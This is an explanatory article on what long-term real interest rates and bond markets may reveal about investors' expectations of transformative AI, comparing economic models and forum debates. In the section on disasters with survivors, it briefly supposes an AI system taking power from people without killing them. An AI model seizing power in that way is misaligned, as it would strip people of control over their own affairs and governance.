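The 31% figure only illustrates the rule under certainty. For their main estimates, Chow and colleagues used the exact formula with a probability of transformative AI for each year. They took these probabilities from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI by comparing trends in computing power with estimates of what the human brain can do. In their smoothed version of her 2022 forecast, the yearly chance is 2% until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. They assumed that when the technology arrives, there is a 15% chance that humanity dies out and an 85% chance that growth jumps from 1.8% to 30%. The 15% was the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund.

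Without any prospect of transformative AI, their model gives a real rate of 2.8%. With Cotra's probabilities, the thirty-year rate is 5.9%, about three points higher. They then made the arrival of AI more or less likely:

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in thirty-year real rate (points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

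These figures are higher than the simple formula's because the chance keeps growing after 2043, and the bond does not pay until about 2053. By then, Cotra's 45% has grown to about 63%. If AI always made the payment worthless, the formula would give a yield 3.4 points higher, close to what Chow and colleagues found with their fuller model.

Their results also show that prosperity and extinction have similar effects on predicted interest rates. The predicted rate was 5.8% when they assumed that AI would certainly be aligned and 6.3% when they assumed that it would certainly kill everyone. No one could detect that half-point difference in real bond yields. If long-term rates did rise because of AI, we could infer that investors expected something enormous, but not whether they were hopeful or afraid.

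From these results Chow and colleagues concluded that markets did not expect AI as early as Cotra did. Their own half-point estimate suggests that rates could not rule out a 10% chance, and they did not claim otherwise. Even their conclusion about Cotra's forecast depends on knowing what the rate would be without AI. Their model put that rate at 2.8%, when the actual rate was 1.6%. The gap of 1.2 points is larger than the effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

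They replied that the model leaves out precautionary saving and other factors that lower the rate, and that adding them would change the level of the rate but not AI's effect on it. This is reasonable, but nobody knows how large those factors are. If they lowered the rate by 1.2 points, expectations of AI added nothing to the actual rate. If they lowered it by two points, AI added 0.8 points, which corresponds to roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2043. For the actual rate to be consistent with Cotra's forecast, the rate without AI would have had to be about −1.4%. That seems unlikely for the end of 2022, though Britain had issued fifty-year debt at a lower rate only a year earlier.

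Chow and colleagues also added a chance that the economy would stop growing. With a 20% chance of stagnation by 2053, which they considered unrealistically high, Cotra's forecast still raised the thirty-year rate by 2.1 points.

### Why they use bonds and not shares

Chow and colleagues give several reasons not to judge what markets expect of AI by the share prices of AI companies and chipmakers. The developer of transformative AI might be a private company with no traded shares, as OpenAI was when they wrote. It might have promised to give away profits above some limit, or a government might seize it. And if the AI is unaligned, the shares will be worthless, along with all other assets.

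A broad share index avoids some of these problems, but growth has two opposing effects on it. Faster growth means larger dividends, and it also means a higher real rate, which makes future dividends worth less today. Suppose a share pays $1 a year and its dividend grows with the economy at the rate g. Ignoring risk, its price is 1/(r − g). Substituting the basic rule for r gives

**price = 1 / [ρ + δ + (θ − 1)g]**

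Faster growth raises the price when θ is below 1, lowers it when θ is above 1, and has no effect on it when θ is 1. The table uses impatience of 2%.

| Risk aversion coefficient θ | Growth 2%, no extinction hazard | Growth 3%, no extinction hazard | Growth 2%, extinction hazard 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $100 | $200 | $50 |
| 1 | $50 | $50 | $33 |
| 2 | $25 | $20 | $20 |

Extinction risk always lowers the price, but good news about growth can double it, leave it alone or reduce it. With θ = 2, a fall from $25 to $20 could mean that investors expect faster growth or that they fear extinction. Economists do not agree on whether θ is above or below 1. Chow and colleagues note that macroeconomists often choose values above 1 and finance researchers values below it. (Their 2023 paper states the condition for growth to lower share prices the wrong way round, although the example that follows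 it is correct.)

They find the prices of land and commodities ambiguous for similar reasons. Both could become very valuable if AI replaced labour but not natural resources, but would be worthless after extinction. An inflation-linked government bond is easier to interpret because its real payment is fixed. Andrews and Farboodi study bonds for the same reason. A share's price can move because investors expect different profits or because they value future money differently, whereas the price of a safe bond reflects only how they value future money.

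### Far-off AI or badly mistaken markets

In the post, Chow and colleagues offered two explanations for low real rates. Either investors are right that transformative AI is unlikely for the next thirty to fifty years, or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come, in which case anyone who recognised this could borrow cheaply or bet on higher rates. They favoured the first explanation because real rates help determine the price of every asset, so investors would be missing large profits if rates were wrong by three percentage points. They therefore thought that people who expected transformative AI within a few years should become less confident.

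Another possibility is that markets are efficient and the basic rule is wrong. Chow and colleagues mention the economist Eugene Fama's point that any test of market efficiency also tests the model used to calculate the correct prices. If the prospect of AI does not raise real rates the way the rule implies, rates could be low even though well-informed investors expect AI soon.

The choice between "far off" and "badly wrong" also leaves out intermediate beliefs. Investors who gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2043 would not be dismissing it, and many forecasters would not call that estimate badly wrong. The dilemma is hardest to escape for someone who was sure in 2023 that AI would transform the world within five years. If investors had given that outcome even a 50% chance, the thirty-year rate would have been 13 percentage points higher by the model's estimate, a difference too large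 to be masked by any plausible error about what the rate would be without AI. That person had to conclude that either investors or the basic rule was wrong.

### Halperin's view in 2025 and 2026

Halperin, now an assistant professor of economics at the University of Virginia, still defends the argument. In the Future of Life Institute's September 2025 podcast episode *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, he said that long-term real rates were not particularly high, but would be if markets expected transformative AI within about thirty years.

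The US thirty-year real rate had reached 2.75% by the time of the Mercatus Center interview on 31 March 2026. Halperin acknowledged that this was the highest in 20 or 25 years, but considered it within the historical range and far below what he would expect if investors believed "what the people in San Francisco believe". He thought the rise since the pandemic was probably due to monetary policy and the fight against inflation. Under the weak-signal formula, a 29% chance that the payment will be worthless would also produce the increase from 1.6% at the end of 2022, so the formula cannot exclude a substantial role for AI.

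He is less sceptical than the argument might suggest, and considers explosive growth quite possible in the long run, perhaps twenty years from now, if AI comes close to automating all human labour. For the next five or ten years, and maybe the next twenty, he thinks the bond market is right not to price in such growth. He also finds it plausible that AI companies will keep growing very fast and cause a boom like that of the late 1990s, without economic growth coming close to 30%.

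Halperin said that growth of 5% a year would be "astounding" but hard to infer from interest rates, which had already risen by three points or more since the depths of the pandemic. With θ = 1, growth of 5% instead of 2% would add three points to the real rate, as much as Cotra's forecast added in the 2023 model. The rise implied by her forecast would therefore be just as hard to interpret, and the post's claim that markets had rejected it looks too confident. Halperin now draws the narrower conclusion from the level of rates that investors do not expect growth of 10% or 30% a year any time soon.

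## The view that AI could leave interest rates flat or lower them

Halperin's conclusion that investors do not expect 10% annual growth soon depends on the assumption that such growth would raise real interest rates. Several economists have built models in which it would raise them very little, or even lower them. If one of those models is right, low rates are weak evidence of what investors expect from AI. These economic models drew more attention after Andrews and Farboodi reported in 2025 that US bond yields tended to fall when companies released new AI models.

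The basic rule, r = ρ + δ + θg, treats the economy as one household that knows how fast its consumption will grow. The rule also assumes that the household's wish to save does not depend on how rich it is, that it keeps buying the same kinds of goods, and that it lends to a government certain to repay. Each argument below drops at least one of these assumptions.

### When bondholders miss the boom

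In an April 2026 paper, Caleb Maresca of New York University described an economy in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe rate falls to near zero. Under the basic rule with a risk aversion coefficient of 1, that faster growth would raise the rate by nine points. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if businesses adopt AI very quickly. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds, grows from 6% to more than 20%.

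The result depends on whose consumption growth belongs in the rule. Suppose total consumption is 100, split equally between company owners and savers who live on wages. AI raises the total by 11%, to 111, but wages fall, so the savers consume 49 and the owners 62. With impatience of 1% and θ = 1, the savers would accept a real rate of 1% − 2% = −1%. The owners, whose consumption grows by 24%, would want to borrow at any rate below 25%. Applying the rule to total consumption gives a rate of 12%, but this treats the owners and savers as a single household.

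If the two groups could trade freely, the owners would borrow from the savers until both agreed on a rate somewhere in between. The rate stays near −1% only if the owners cannot borrow or do not dare to. Their gains might be tied up in a company they cannot yet sell, or might be too uncertain to borrow against. The savers then set the price of the safe bond, because it depends on how much they want to lend. As Andrews and Farboodi describe Maresca's mechanism, AI shifts wealth towards people who invest in risky assets, while those who set the price of the safe bond miss the capital gains or see their labour lose value. This also answers Chow and colleagues' point that rich investors influence prices most, since the rich may set the price of shares without setting the price of safe bonds.

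The large equity premium is the hardest part of the result to accept. Anyone who could borrow at a rate near zero and buy shares would expect to earn more than 20% a year. After ten years, $100 of shares bought this way would be worth about $620 on average. For the safe rate to stay low, that trade must be impossible or too frightening for almost everyone who might try it. The large holders of US government debt also include foreign governments, the Federal Reserve and pension funds, which do not clearly belong to either group. Members of a pension fund that owns both shares and bonds would gain from the boom, and people who expect to be richer have less reason to accept a rate near zero.

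### A race for wealth that raises rates

A year earlier the same author had reached the opposite result. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumed that transformative AI will replace all human labour on the day it arrives and that the growth of productivity will then jump from 1.8% to 30% a year. The total amount of labour stays the same, but AI systems now do it, and households receive the income from those systems according to how much capital they own on that day. A household's share of the AI labour, compared with the average, is

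(kᵢ / K)^λ ÷ average of (k / K)^λ over all households

where kᵢ is the household's capital, K is average capital and λ sets how much wealth counts. When λ is 0, every household gets the same share, and the model reduces to Chow and colleagues' case of aligned AI. When λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital than another gets 10% more AI labour. When λ is 4, it gets 46% more.

Maresca took the probability of AI arriving in each year from forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus. With λ at 1, one-year interest rates rose to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% when wealth did not count. Chow and colleagues' argument relied on long-term bonds, but in Maresca's model even a one-year loan becomes expensive, because AI might arrive during that year and people want to have capital when it does.

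Borrowing does not become cheaper in Maresca's model, despite the race to save, because households receive AI labour according to how much capital they own, and bonds do not count. Suppose that each dollar of capital will bring its owner AI labour worth $5 if AI arrives, and that there is a 2% chance of that happening this year. That chance is worth about 10 cents per dollar of capital, so nobody will hold a bond unless it pays about ten percentage points more than the ordinary return on machines and buildings. Meanwhile, households build up so much capital that its ordinary return falls. Because the households are all alike, each ends up with an average share of the AI labour and has given up consumption without gaining a larger share, which Maresca compares to a prisoner's dilemma.

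Blockworks, a financial news outlet, noted that one economist had written both papers. The result depends on whether the people who price bonds also share in the gains from AI. In the 2025 model everyone does, so lenders give up a valuable stake and demand a high rate in return. In the 2026 model bondholders have no such stake to give up, and some of them expect to become poorer. The 2025 result also depends on the assumption that bonds earn no share of AI labour. If a dollar in bonds brought as much AI labour as a dollar in capital, bonds would not have to pay more than capital, and the extra saving would push rates down.

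Both papers are theoretical, so neither can establish which investors set the price of safe bonds. Maresca concluded from the second that long-term yields are an unreliable signal of what markets expect of transformative AI.

### Owners who save more as they get richer

Rates could fall even if wages rise, provided most of the gains go to people who save much of them. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, Caballero (2026) divided the economy into workers, who spend everything they earn, and capitalists, who own all the capital. Capitalists value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it can buy, so they want to save more as they get richer.

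Let W be their wealth, c their consumption and κ the strength of their liking for wealth. Once wealth and consumption have stopped changing, the return R on their wealth must satisfy two conditions:

R = ρ − κc and c = R × W

The first gives the return at which capitalists are content to keep the wealth they have. The second means that they spend exactly what it earns. Together they give

**R = ρ / (1 + κW)**

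With impatience of 4% and κW equal to 1, the rate is 2%. If AI triples the capitalists' wealth, κW rises to 3 and the rate falls to 1%. If they did not value wealth for its own sake, κ would be zero and the rate would be 4% however rich they became. Consumption has stopped growing at this point, so consumption smoothing, which raises rates in the basic rule, no longer affects the rate.

AI makes the capitalists richer by doing tasks that workers used to do, so the income from those tasks goes to the owners of the machines. Wages still rise in this model because each worker has more ordinary equipment, but workers receive a smaller share of output. Because wages rise, Andrews and Farboodi consider the model a more optimistic explanation of falling yields than Maresca's. They also note that data support its main assumption that wealthy households consume a smaller share of their income and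 wealth than other households do.

In the July 2026 version of the paper, the low rate comes only after a boom. The economy can settle with little AI capital or a great deal. Investors who value capital correctly will never move it from the first state to the second, but a period of excessive optimism can. Investors overestimate the returns on AI, share prices rise, and companies build data centres. According to the revised abstract, Caballero expects the real rate to rise during this phase, as capitalists postpone consumption to pay for the building. If the optimism lasts long enough, share prices eventually fall but the data centres remain, and the rate settles at a lower level than before. If it ends too soon, the economy returns to the state with little AI capital.

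Good news about AI could therefore raise some yields and lower others. Suppose the rate starts at 2%, rises to 4% during a ten-year boom and then settles at 1%. The yield on a ten-year bond would double to 4%, while the yield on a thirty-year bond would stay close to 2%, the average rate over the thirty years. A shorter or milder boom would lower the thirty-year yield, but yields on short bonds should still rise.

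Spending on AI suggests that the economy is still in the boom phase, if the model applies at all. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) report that the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 total about $755 billion, or 2.4% of US GDP. Andrews and Farboodi mention that good news could instead reduce investment, because companies that cannot undo an investment may wait until they know more, and borrow less in the meantime. This may apply to firms deciding how to use AI, but hardly to the five companies building it.

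### Disasters that people survive

Fear of AI can also lower interest rates, as long as people expect to survive what they fear. The economist Robert Barro used rare disasters to explain asset prices in general. In his account, a disaster makes people poor, so a bond that keeps paying becomes very valuable to them. They accept a low return on the bond beforehand, much as they pay for insurance.

The balance between lending and consuming from the basic rule can include such a disaster. Let p be the yearly chance that it happens and L the fraction of consumption that the survivors lose. Then

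**1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^θ / [1 − p + p × (1 − L)^(−θ)]**

For extinction, the last term disappears and the denominator is just 1 − p.

With impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and θ = 2, the safe real rate without any disaster is 5.1%. A 1% yearly chance that consumption halves lowers the rate by about three points, to 2.0%, because a unit of consumption is worth four times as much to someone who has half as much, which makes the denominator 0.99 + 0.01 × 4 = 1.03. A 1% yearly chance of extinction instead makes the denominator 0.99 and raises the rate by about one point, to 6.1%. The table gives the rate for other losses, each with a 1% yearly chance.

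| What happens in the disaster | Safe real rate |
|---|---|
| No disaster possible | 5.1% |
| Survivors lose 10% of consumption | 4.8% |
| Survivors lose 25% | 4.3% |
| Survivors lose 50% | 2.0% |
| Survivors lose 75% | −8.6% |
| Nobody survives | 6.1% |

The safe rate falls at an increasing pace as the expected disaster gets worse, but it jumps above its starting point if the disaster would kill everyone. Investors who fear extinction therefore push the rate up, while those who fear a disaster that leaves survivors push it down, and the two effects can cancel out. Suppose that investors see a 1% yearly chance of an AI disaster that kills everyone in three cases out of four and halves consumption in the fourth. The effects then offset each other exactly, and the safe rate stays at 5.1%. Bond yields would not reveal the roughly 20% chance of extinction within thirty years.

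The effect depends heavily on θ. If θ were 1, a 1% chance that consumption halves would lower the rate by only about one point. The effect also depends on whether the government keeps paying its debts after the disaster. If bondholders expected to receive half of what they were owed, the rate would fall by about one point instead of three, and if they expected a quarter, it would not fall at all. Even a quarter may be optimistic for some AI disasters. An AI system that took power from people without killing them might not repay US government debt.

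Investors in Chen's model face a disaster of this kind, a sudden leap in AI, and buy AI shares as protection against it. The leap raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less while the owners of private AI companies become rich. The household cannot buy shares in those private companies, but it can buy publicly traded AI shares, whose dividends more than triple after the leap.

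With a 1% yearly chance of the leap and no risk of extinction, investors would pay 26.5 times the yearly dividend for AI shares and 13.3 times for other shares. If one leap in five killed everyone, the multiples would be 20.5 and 12.0. Extinction risk makes both kinds of share cheaper and narrows the gap between them, because AI shares offer no protection if everyone dies.

Chen calculated share prices, not interest rates, but the same assumptions imply a safe rate. Adding a 1% chance of the leap to the model lowers that rate from 12.8% to 10.4%. The direction of the change is more believable than the level, since no long-term real rate in the United States has been anywhere near 10% in recent decades. The level is so high because a θ of 4, combined with steady growth, makes people very eager to borrow. With those numbers, the leap would lower the rate unless it killed everyone in at least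 about two cases out of three.

### Booms that may not come

Uncertainty can keep rates nearly flat even when nobody expects to become poorer. Wachter and Wachter estimated that justifying the five technology companies' spending would take average long-run growth of about 7% a year, with a great deal of risk around that average. In their model, this growth depends on rare leaps that each multiply the AI sector's productivity by about 2.7. After 2030, the chance of a leap is roughly 4% a year. If growth rose from 2% to 7%, the basic rule with θ = 1 would add about five points to the real rate. In their model, the safe rate rises by only about half a point, while the equity premium rises by about three points.

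A simpler case gives nearly the same answer. Suppose there is a 4% chance each year that everyone's consumption doubles, which adds four percentage points to average growth. With a risk aversion coefficient of 3, a dollar is worth only one-eighth as much after the doubling. Investors who weight each future by the value of a dollar in it will treat the 4% chance like a 0.5% chance, and the safe rate rises by half a point. Shares in the whole economy pay off mainly in futures where an extra dollar is worth little, so investors demand a high average return to hold them.

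This works only because Wachter and Wachter separate the dislike of risk, which they set at 3, from the wish to smooth consumption over time, which they set at 1. In the simplest models one number measures both, and if that number is 3, the same 4% chance of doubling raises the safe rate by about 3.6 points, because people so keen to smooth their spending would want to borrow heavily against even a small chance of riches. So whether a likely but uncertain boom would be visible in bond yields depends on a distinction that the basic rule leaves out. Economists who study asset prices often make this distinction because a single number doesn't explain share returns and safe rates well together.

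### New things to spend money on

Richer people value an extra dollar less because they have already bought the things they wanted most. But technology may keep creating new things for them to want. In the January 2025 post on Marginal Revolution, Nicholas Decker gave the example of television, which has become cheaper and much better. If AI improves goods without changing their price, he argued, a dollar will bring more enjoyment in the future than it does today. People would then want to save more, which would lower interest rates, so falling rates could be a sign that transformative AI is coming.

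Better quality alone may not make people save more. Suppose every good becomes twice as good at the same price, and one new good is as useful as two old ones. A dollar now buys twice as much, but the household also has twice as much already. The value of an extra dollar is multiplied by 2^(1−θ). With θ = 0.5 it rises by 41%, as Decker expects. With θ = 1 it doesn't change, and with θ = 2 it falls by half. Whether better goods would make people save more therefore depends on the disputed value of θ.

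The argument is stronger for goods that are new in kind. Andrews and Farboodi point to models by Scanlon and by Trammell in which the variety of goods keeps growing. A simple version has people spreading their spending evenly over all the goods that exist. Someone who spends $100 on ten goods spends $10 on each. If her budget doubles and the list of goods does not, she spends $20 on each, and the last dollar matters less to her. If the list doubles too, she still spends $10 on each good, and the last dollar is worth as much as it was before. When variety grows at the rate m, the basic rule becomes

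r = ρ + δ + θ × (g − m)

If variety grows by 20% a year, the real rate in the earlier example of 30% growth falls from 31% to 11%. If variety keeps pace with consumption, the rate is 1%, and bond yields would show no sign that anything unusual was coming.

An economy growing by 30% a year might well produce many new goods, since much of that growth would have to come from invention. But the argument holds only if variety grows nearly as fast as spending, and much of what people buy is housing, food and travel, which they could have more of. New goods have also been appearing for two centuries. If they always kept an extra dollar as valuable as before, past growth should not have raised real rates either, and economists can check whether it did.

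New goods do not change δ, so the fear of extinction still raises the rate even if variety cancels the whole effect of a boom. An investor who accepted this argument would take higher long-term real rates as a sign that markets see a greater risk of extinction, but could not use rates to learn about expected growth. Andrews and Farboodi list two more cases in which faster growth might not raise rates. In one, people judge their consumption against everyone else's, which rises with the economy. In the other, people do not look far enough ahead to react.

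### Government debt that becomes safer

The arguments so far concern how much people value a payment that is certain to arrive. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) question whether payments on government debt are certain. Future primary surpluses (tax revenue minus all spending except interest) back that debt. Faster growth should make those surpluses larger and the debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield on it even if the rate on a perfectly safe loan went up.

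They start from estimates by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for the US Congress. If productivity grows by 0.1 percentage points a year less than expected over a decade, the government loses $572 billion of revenue and saves only $43 billion of mandatory spending. Tax revenue responds strongly because people move into higher tax brackets as their incomes rise. Spending changes less because the cost of health care for the elderly depends mainly on the number of elderly people, and pensions already being paid rise with prices, not wages.

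Kung, Lustig and Paron applied the same sensitivities in the other direction to the CBO's thirty-year budget forecast. An extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year raised the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion. They estimated that nominal Treasury yields would fall by about 70 basis points if markets fully priced this in. The two figures are roughly consistent, since the gain is 4% of the debt's value of about $32 trillion, and a 4% higher price on debt that falls due in six years on average means a yield about 0.7 points lower. With half a point of extra growth, the gain is $6.5 trillion, and debt reaches 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%.

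An extra 0.1 points of growth is a modest assumption. KfW (2026), the German state development bank, reports that the CBO forecasts AI will add this much, while the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas and Goldman Sachs each estimate 0.3 points.

The estimate already allows for consumption smoothing, because Kung, Lustig and Paron let real rates rise about one for one with growth in the long run. This removes nearly half of the gain. Without it, the extra 0.1 points would have been worth $2.5 trillion. But the size of the effect on yields is uncertain even within their post. In the closing notes, they give 101 basis points for the same scenario and don't explain the difference. They attribute 39 of those points to lower expected inflation, 44 to a smaller term premium and 17 to the extra price that investors pay for the convenience of holding Treasuries. The fall in expected inflation would not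 lower the real yield on TIPS.

A larger problem is that bondholders can never collect more than the government promised them. If surpluses turn out larger than the debt requires, taxpayers get the difference. The calculation counts all the surpluses behind the debt, but bondholders stop gaining once the debt is perfectly safe. By the same method, for example, an extra percentage point of growth would raise the value of the debt by 108%. Bonds with fixed payments due in six years could double in price only if their yields fell far below zero, and investors would rather hold cash.

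The surpluses are partly an assumption. The CBO's forecast implies deficits over the next thirty years with a present value of $12.5 trillion. The market value of the debt therefore depends entirely on surpluses after 2055, and Kung, Lustig and Paron chose the size of those surpluses so that the total would match today's prices. Congress might also give the windfall away. They note that Congress did this in 2001 and 2003, when tax cuts used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years.

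The argument is most convincing for small changes in growth. Under the basic rule with θ = 1, an extra 0.1 points of growth adds only about 0.1 points to the real rate, which safer public finances could easily outweigh. But no improvement in public finances could offset the 28 points that growth of 30% would add. PIMCO, an investment firm that manages bond funds and benefits from demand for bonds, expects AI to lower real rates over the medium term through safer public finances and precautionary saving, though it accepts that AI may eventually raise growth.

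### How to tell the explanations apart

Several of these mechanisms would lower Treasury yields, so economists have to look at other prices to tell them apart. One is the price of a credit default swap, which works like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a yearly fee and receives compensation if the borrower, here the US government, fails to pay. The table shows what each mechanism predicts when investors come to expect more from AI or to fear it more.

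| Mechanism | US government bonds | Shares | Insurance against US default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule: certain boom | Real yields rise, most at long maturities | Prices rise or fall, depending on θ | No direct effect |
| Basic rule: extinction | Real yields rise | Prices fall | No direct effect |
| Bondholders miss the boom | Yields fall slightly at all maturities | Average return over bonds rises sharply | No direct effect |
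| Race for wealth | Yields rise sharply, even on one-year bonds | Investors accept lower earnings on capital | No direct effect |
| Owners save more as they get richer | Yields rise during the boom and are lower afterwards | AI shares rise, then fall back | No direct effect |
| Disaster with survivors | Yields fall if the government keeps paying | AI shares rise compared with others, if they pay off in the disaster | Dearer if the government might stop paying |
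| Uncertain boom | Real yields rise slightly | Average return over bonds rises by about three points | No direct effect |
| New kinds of goods | Real yields rise less than under the basic rule, or fall | Prices rise, because future dividends are worth more | No direct effect |
| Safer government debt | Nominal yields fall more than TIPS yields | No direct effect | Cheaper |

Andrews and Farboodi use the price of default insurance to separate the last mechanism from most of the others. The test is imperfect because the insurance covers missed payments but not inflation. A government in financial trouble can let prices rise and repay its debts in dollars that are worth less. If good news about AI made investors less afraid of that, nominal yields would fall while the price of the insurance stayed the same.

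If AI makes only the government a safer borrower, Treasury yields should fall while corporate bond yields stay the same, widening the gap between them. If people value all safe payments more, both yields should fall together. But news about AI also changes the chance that particular companies will go bankrupt, especially those that have borrowed to build data centres, so the gap can move for reasons unrelated to the government.

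These prices can't be used to tell whether yields are low because bondholders miss the boom or because the variety of goods is growing. Both can lower the yields on all safe bonds while total consumption grows quickly, and neither directly affects default insurance. Bondholders fall behind in the first case and live better than ever in the second, but this difference would show up in wages and household spending only after AI had begun to change them.

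## The view that markets are mistaken, and whether anyone could profit from correcting them

The models in which AI leaves interest rates flat still assume that bond investors have thought about AI and priced it sensibly. Many readers of the 2023 blog post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish objected on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, whose members had discussed AI risk for years, that investors had mispriced AI. Some thought that traders had never considered transformative AI. Others thought that even a trader who saw it coming could not make money by correcting the price, at least if she expected it to kill everyone.

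### Whether traders have thought about it

A commenter argued in a prominent LessWrong reply that market prices reflect only the information traders use. Share prices are informative because analysts study companies' products, customers and managers, and the analysts who do this well get more money to trade with. The commenter doubted that anyone at a trading firm had a probability of transformative AI in a spreadsheet, let alone one linked to interest rates. If a few traders did, they controlled far too little money to move the price of government bonds.

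Chow and colleagues had anticipated this in the post. They estimated that correcting a three-percentage-point error in real rates would be worth about $1 trillion in the US Treasury market alone, though they accepted that practical obstacles to trading might let the error persist.

Critics pointed out that share prices were slow to fall at the start of the Covid pandemic. Experts had warned of a pandemic for decades, and by early 2020 anyone following the news closely could see one coming. Several forum members said they had made large profits from the delay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, also cited the 2008 financial crisis. Some traders foresaw it and became rich, but they could not move enough money to correct the wider market in advance.

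Both cases show that markets can fail to price in something large. But share prices fell within weeks once Covid spread, and the mortgage market collapsed within a few years, so the people who had been right profited. An error about AI would have to last much longer, through years in which AI was constantly in the news, so ignorance is a less plausible explanation now than it was in January 2023. Still, an analyst who studies AI companies all day may never have asked what 30% growth would do to a thirty-year bond.

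Another commenter, who had talked to investors, offered more direct evidence. He said most people who controlled large sums did not expect explosive growth or very powerful AI soon. The few who did were buying AI shares, which they expected to earn them more than a bet on interest rates. On his account, low yields do reflect what most bond investors believe, as Chow and colleagues claimed, but the people who have thought hardest about AI have bought shares instead.

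Many owners of government debt would also be slow to act, whatever they believed. Regulations push banks and pension funds to hold it, and a pension manager who stopped providing for payments after 2045 because she expected the world to end would probably lose her job. Hedge funds can trade more freely, but they mostly buy thirty-year bonds to profit from price changes over the coming months. This need not make the price wrong. Each buyer cares what the next buyer will pay, so information about the distant future can still reach today's price, but only through people who expect to be alive to sell.

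### Why foreseeing extinction may not pay

Yudkowsky's reply focused on this last condition. He thought the post had conflated two ideas. He accepted that someone who knows for certain that everyone will die in 2030 need not save for retirement, but denied that she should also expect to profit by betting on higher real rates.

A trade makes money when other people come to agree with the trader. Usually an event forces them to agree, such as a company reporting its profits or a virus filling the hospitals. Extinction would leave no one to agree afterwards, so agreement would have to come beforehand, while the danger was still a matter of opinion. Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that the whole market would accept, two years ahead, that AI was about to kill everyone. A bond trader who acted on that belief would risk her job, and would be dead if she turned out to be right. So in his view,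 low real rates show only that investors do not expect other investors to become convinced of doom in the next few years.

Suppose an asset will pay $100 on the day after transformative AI arrives, and that money will be useless by then because people are either dead or too rich to need it. Whoever owns the asset on the last day gets nothing of value, so an investor who knows this will not buy it the day before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, which makes the asset worth nothing today unless its owner hopes to sell it to somebody who has not worked this out.

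An investor who believes in doom can still save less and spend more, but this barely raises interest rates. If the world saves $25 trillion a year, a thousand rich investors who each spent an extra $10 million would reduce its saving by 0.04%. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated that tens of millions of people would have to change their habits before rates moved noticeably. He concluded that rates reflect the views of well-off households in America and Europe more than those of the best-informed investors.

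Chow and colleagues had briefly granted in the post that the market might never correct itself if an unaligned AI killed everyone overnight. But they argued that anyone who refused the bet for that reason must both expect a very sudden takeover and have a low opinion of markets. If AI first caused a few years of rapid growth, or a series of frightening accidents, other investors would notice, rates would rise, and anyone who had bet on the rise could profit. Yudkowsky answered that his position did not require distrusting markets in general, only recognizing that they work badly where "nobody ever says 'oops'".

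This disagreement is mostly about how AI will develop. Bond prices can reflect the fear of extinction in the ordinary way if the warning lasts for several years, but not if it lasts for a week. In either case, Yudkowsky's argument does not apply to a boom, because people would live to see it.

### Borrowing, betting against bonds and buying AI shares

Someone who thinks markets underrate transformative AI could take out a long-term loan and spend the money, bet against long-term bonds, or buy shares in AI companies. The table distinguishes between someone who expects a boom and someone who expects extinction.

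| Trade | When the gain arrives | Cost of waiting | If other investors never change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow long and spend | At once | Interest, and repayment if the world goes on | Both have already had the benefit |
| Bet against long bonds | When yields rise | Fees for borrowing the bonds | Boom: pays once growth itself raises rates. Doom: never pays |
| Buy AI shares | When AI companies' prospects improve | Money tied up, and the risk that prices fall | Boom: pays if profits reach shareholders. Doom: never pays |

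Borrowing is the only one of these trades that can pay off without other investors coming to agree. A woman who borrows $100,000 at a real rate of 3%, with everything due after twenty years, will owe about $181,000 in today's money. If she thinks extinction before then is more than about 45% likely, her expected repayment is less than the $100,000 she borrowed. If she expects a boom to multiply her income by ten, she can expect repaying $181,000 to feel about as hard as repaying $18,000 would today.

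Lenders for this trade are hard to find. Banks rarely make large unsecured loans for personal spending with nothing due for twenty years, because many of the people who wanted one would default. In the 2023 thread, Yudkowsky said he would wait to borrow until AI was plainly closer, somebody was offering long-term loans, and he had something useful to do with the money. A mortgage is the closest most households can get, but the payments begin immediately. On a thirty-year mortgage of $100,000 at 6%, a borrower pays about $36,000 in the first five years. If the world ended then, her net gain would be about $64,000.

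Chow and colleagues suggested borrowing money to donate, for example to research on AI safety. The donor gets what she wants as soon as the research begins, so the plan works even if humanity suddenly goes extinct afterwards.

Investors can bet against bonds by borrowing and selling them. Chow and colleagues proposed doing this with LTPZ, a fund of long-dated TIPS. They estimated that a three-percentage-point rise in real rates would lower the fund's price by 60%. They got this figure by multiplying three points by the fund's average maturity of about twenty years, an approximation that is inaccurate for large changes. For a single payment due in twenty years, a rise in the real yield from 1.6% to 4.6% lowers the price by 44%. Chow and colleagues also noted that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had written publicly about betting against thirty-year government bonds.

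Waiting for that gain is expensive. One forum member found that the fee for borrowing shares in the fund had ranged from 4% to 6.4% a year. At 5%, the fees would use up the whole 44% in about nine years. Smaller rises in rates would earn little after fees. A rise from 1.6% to 2.75%, like the one in the thirty-year rate between the end of 2022 and March 2026, would have lowered the price by about 20%, and the fees would have taken most of that.

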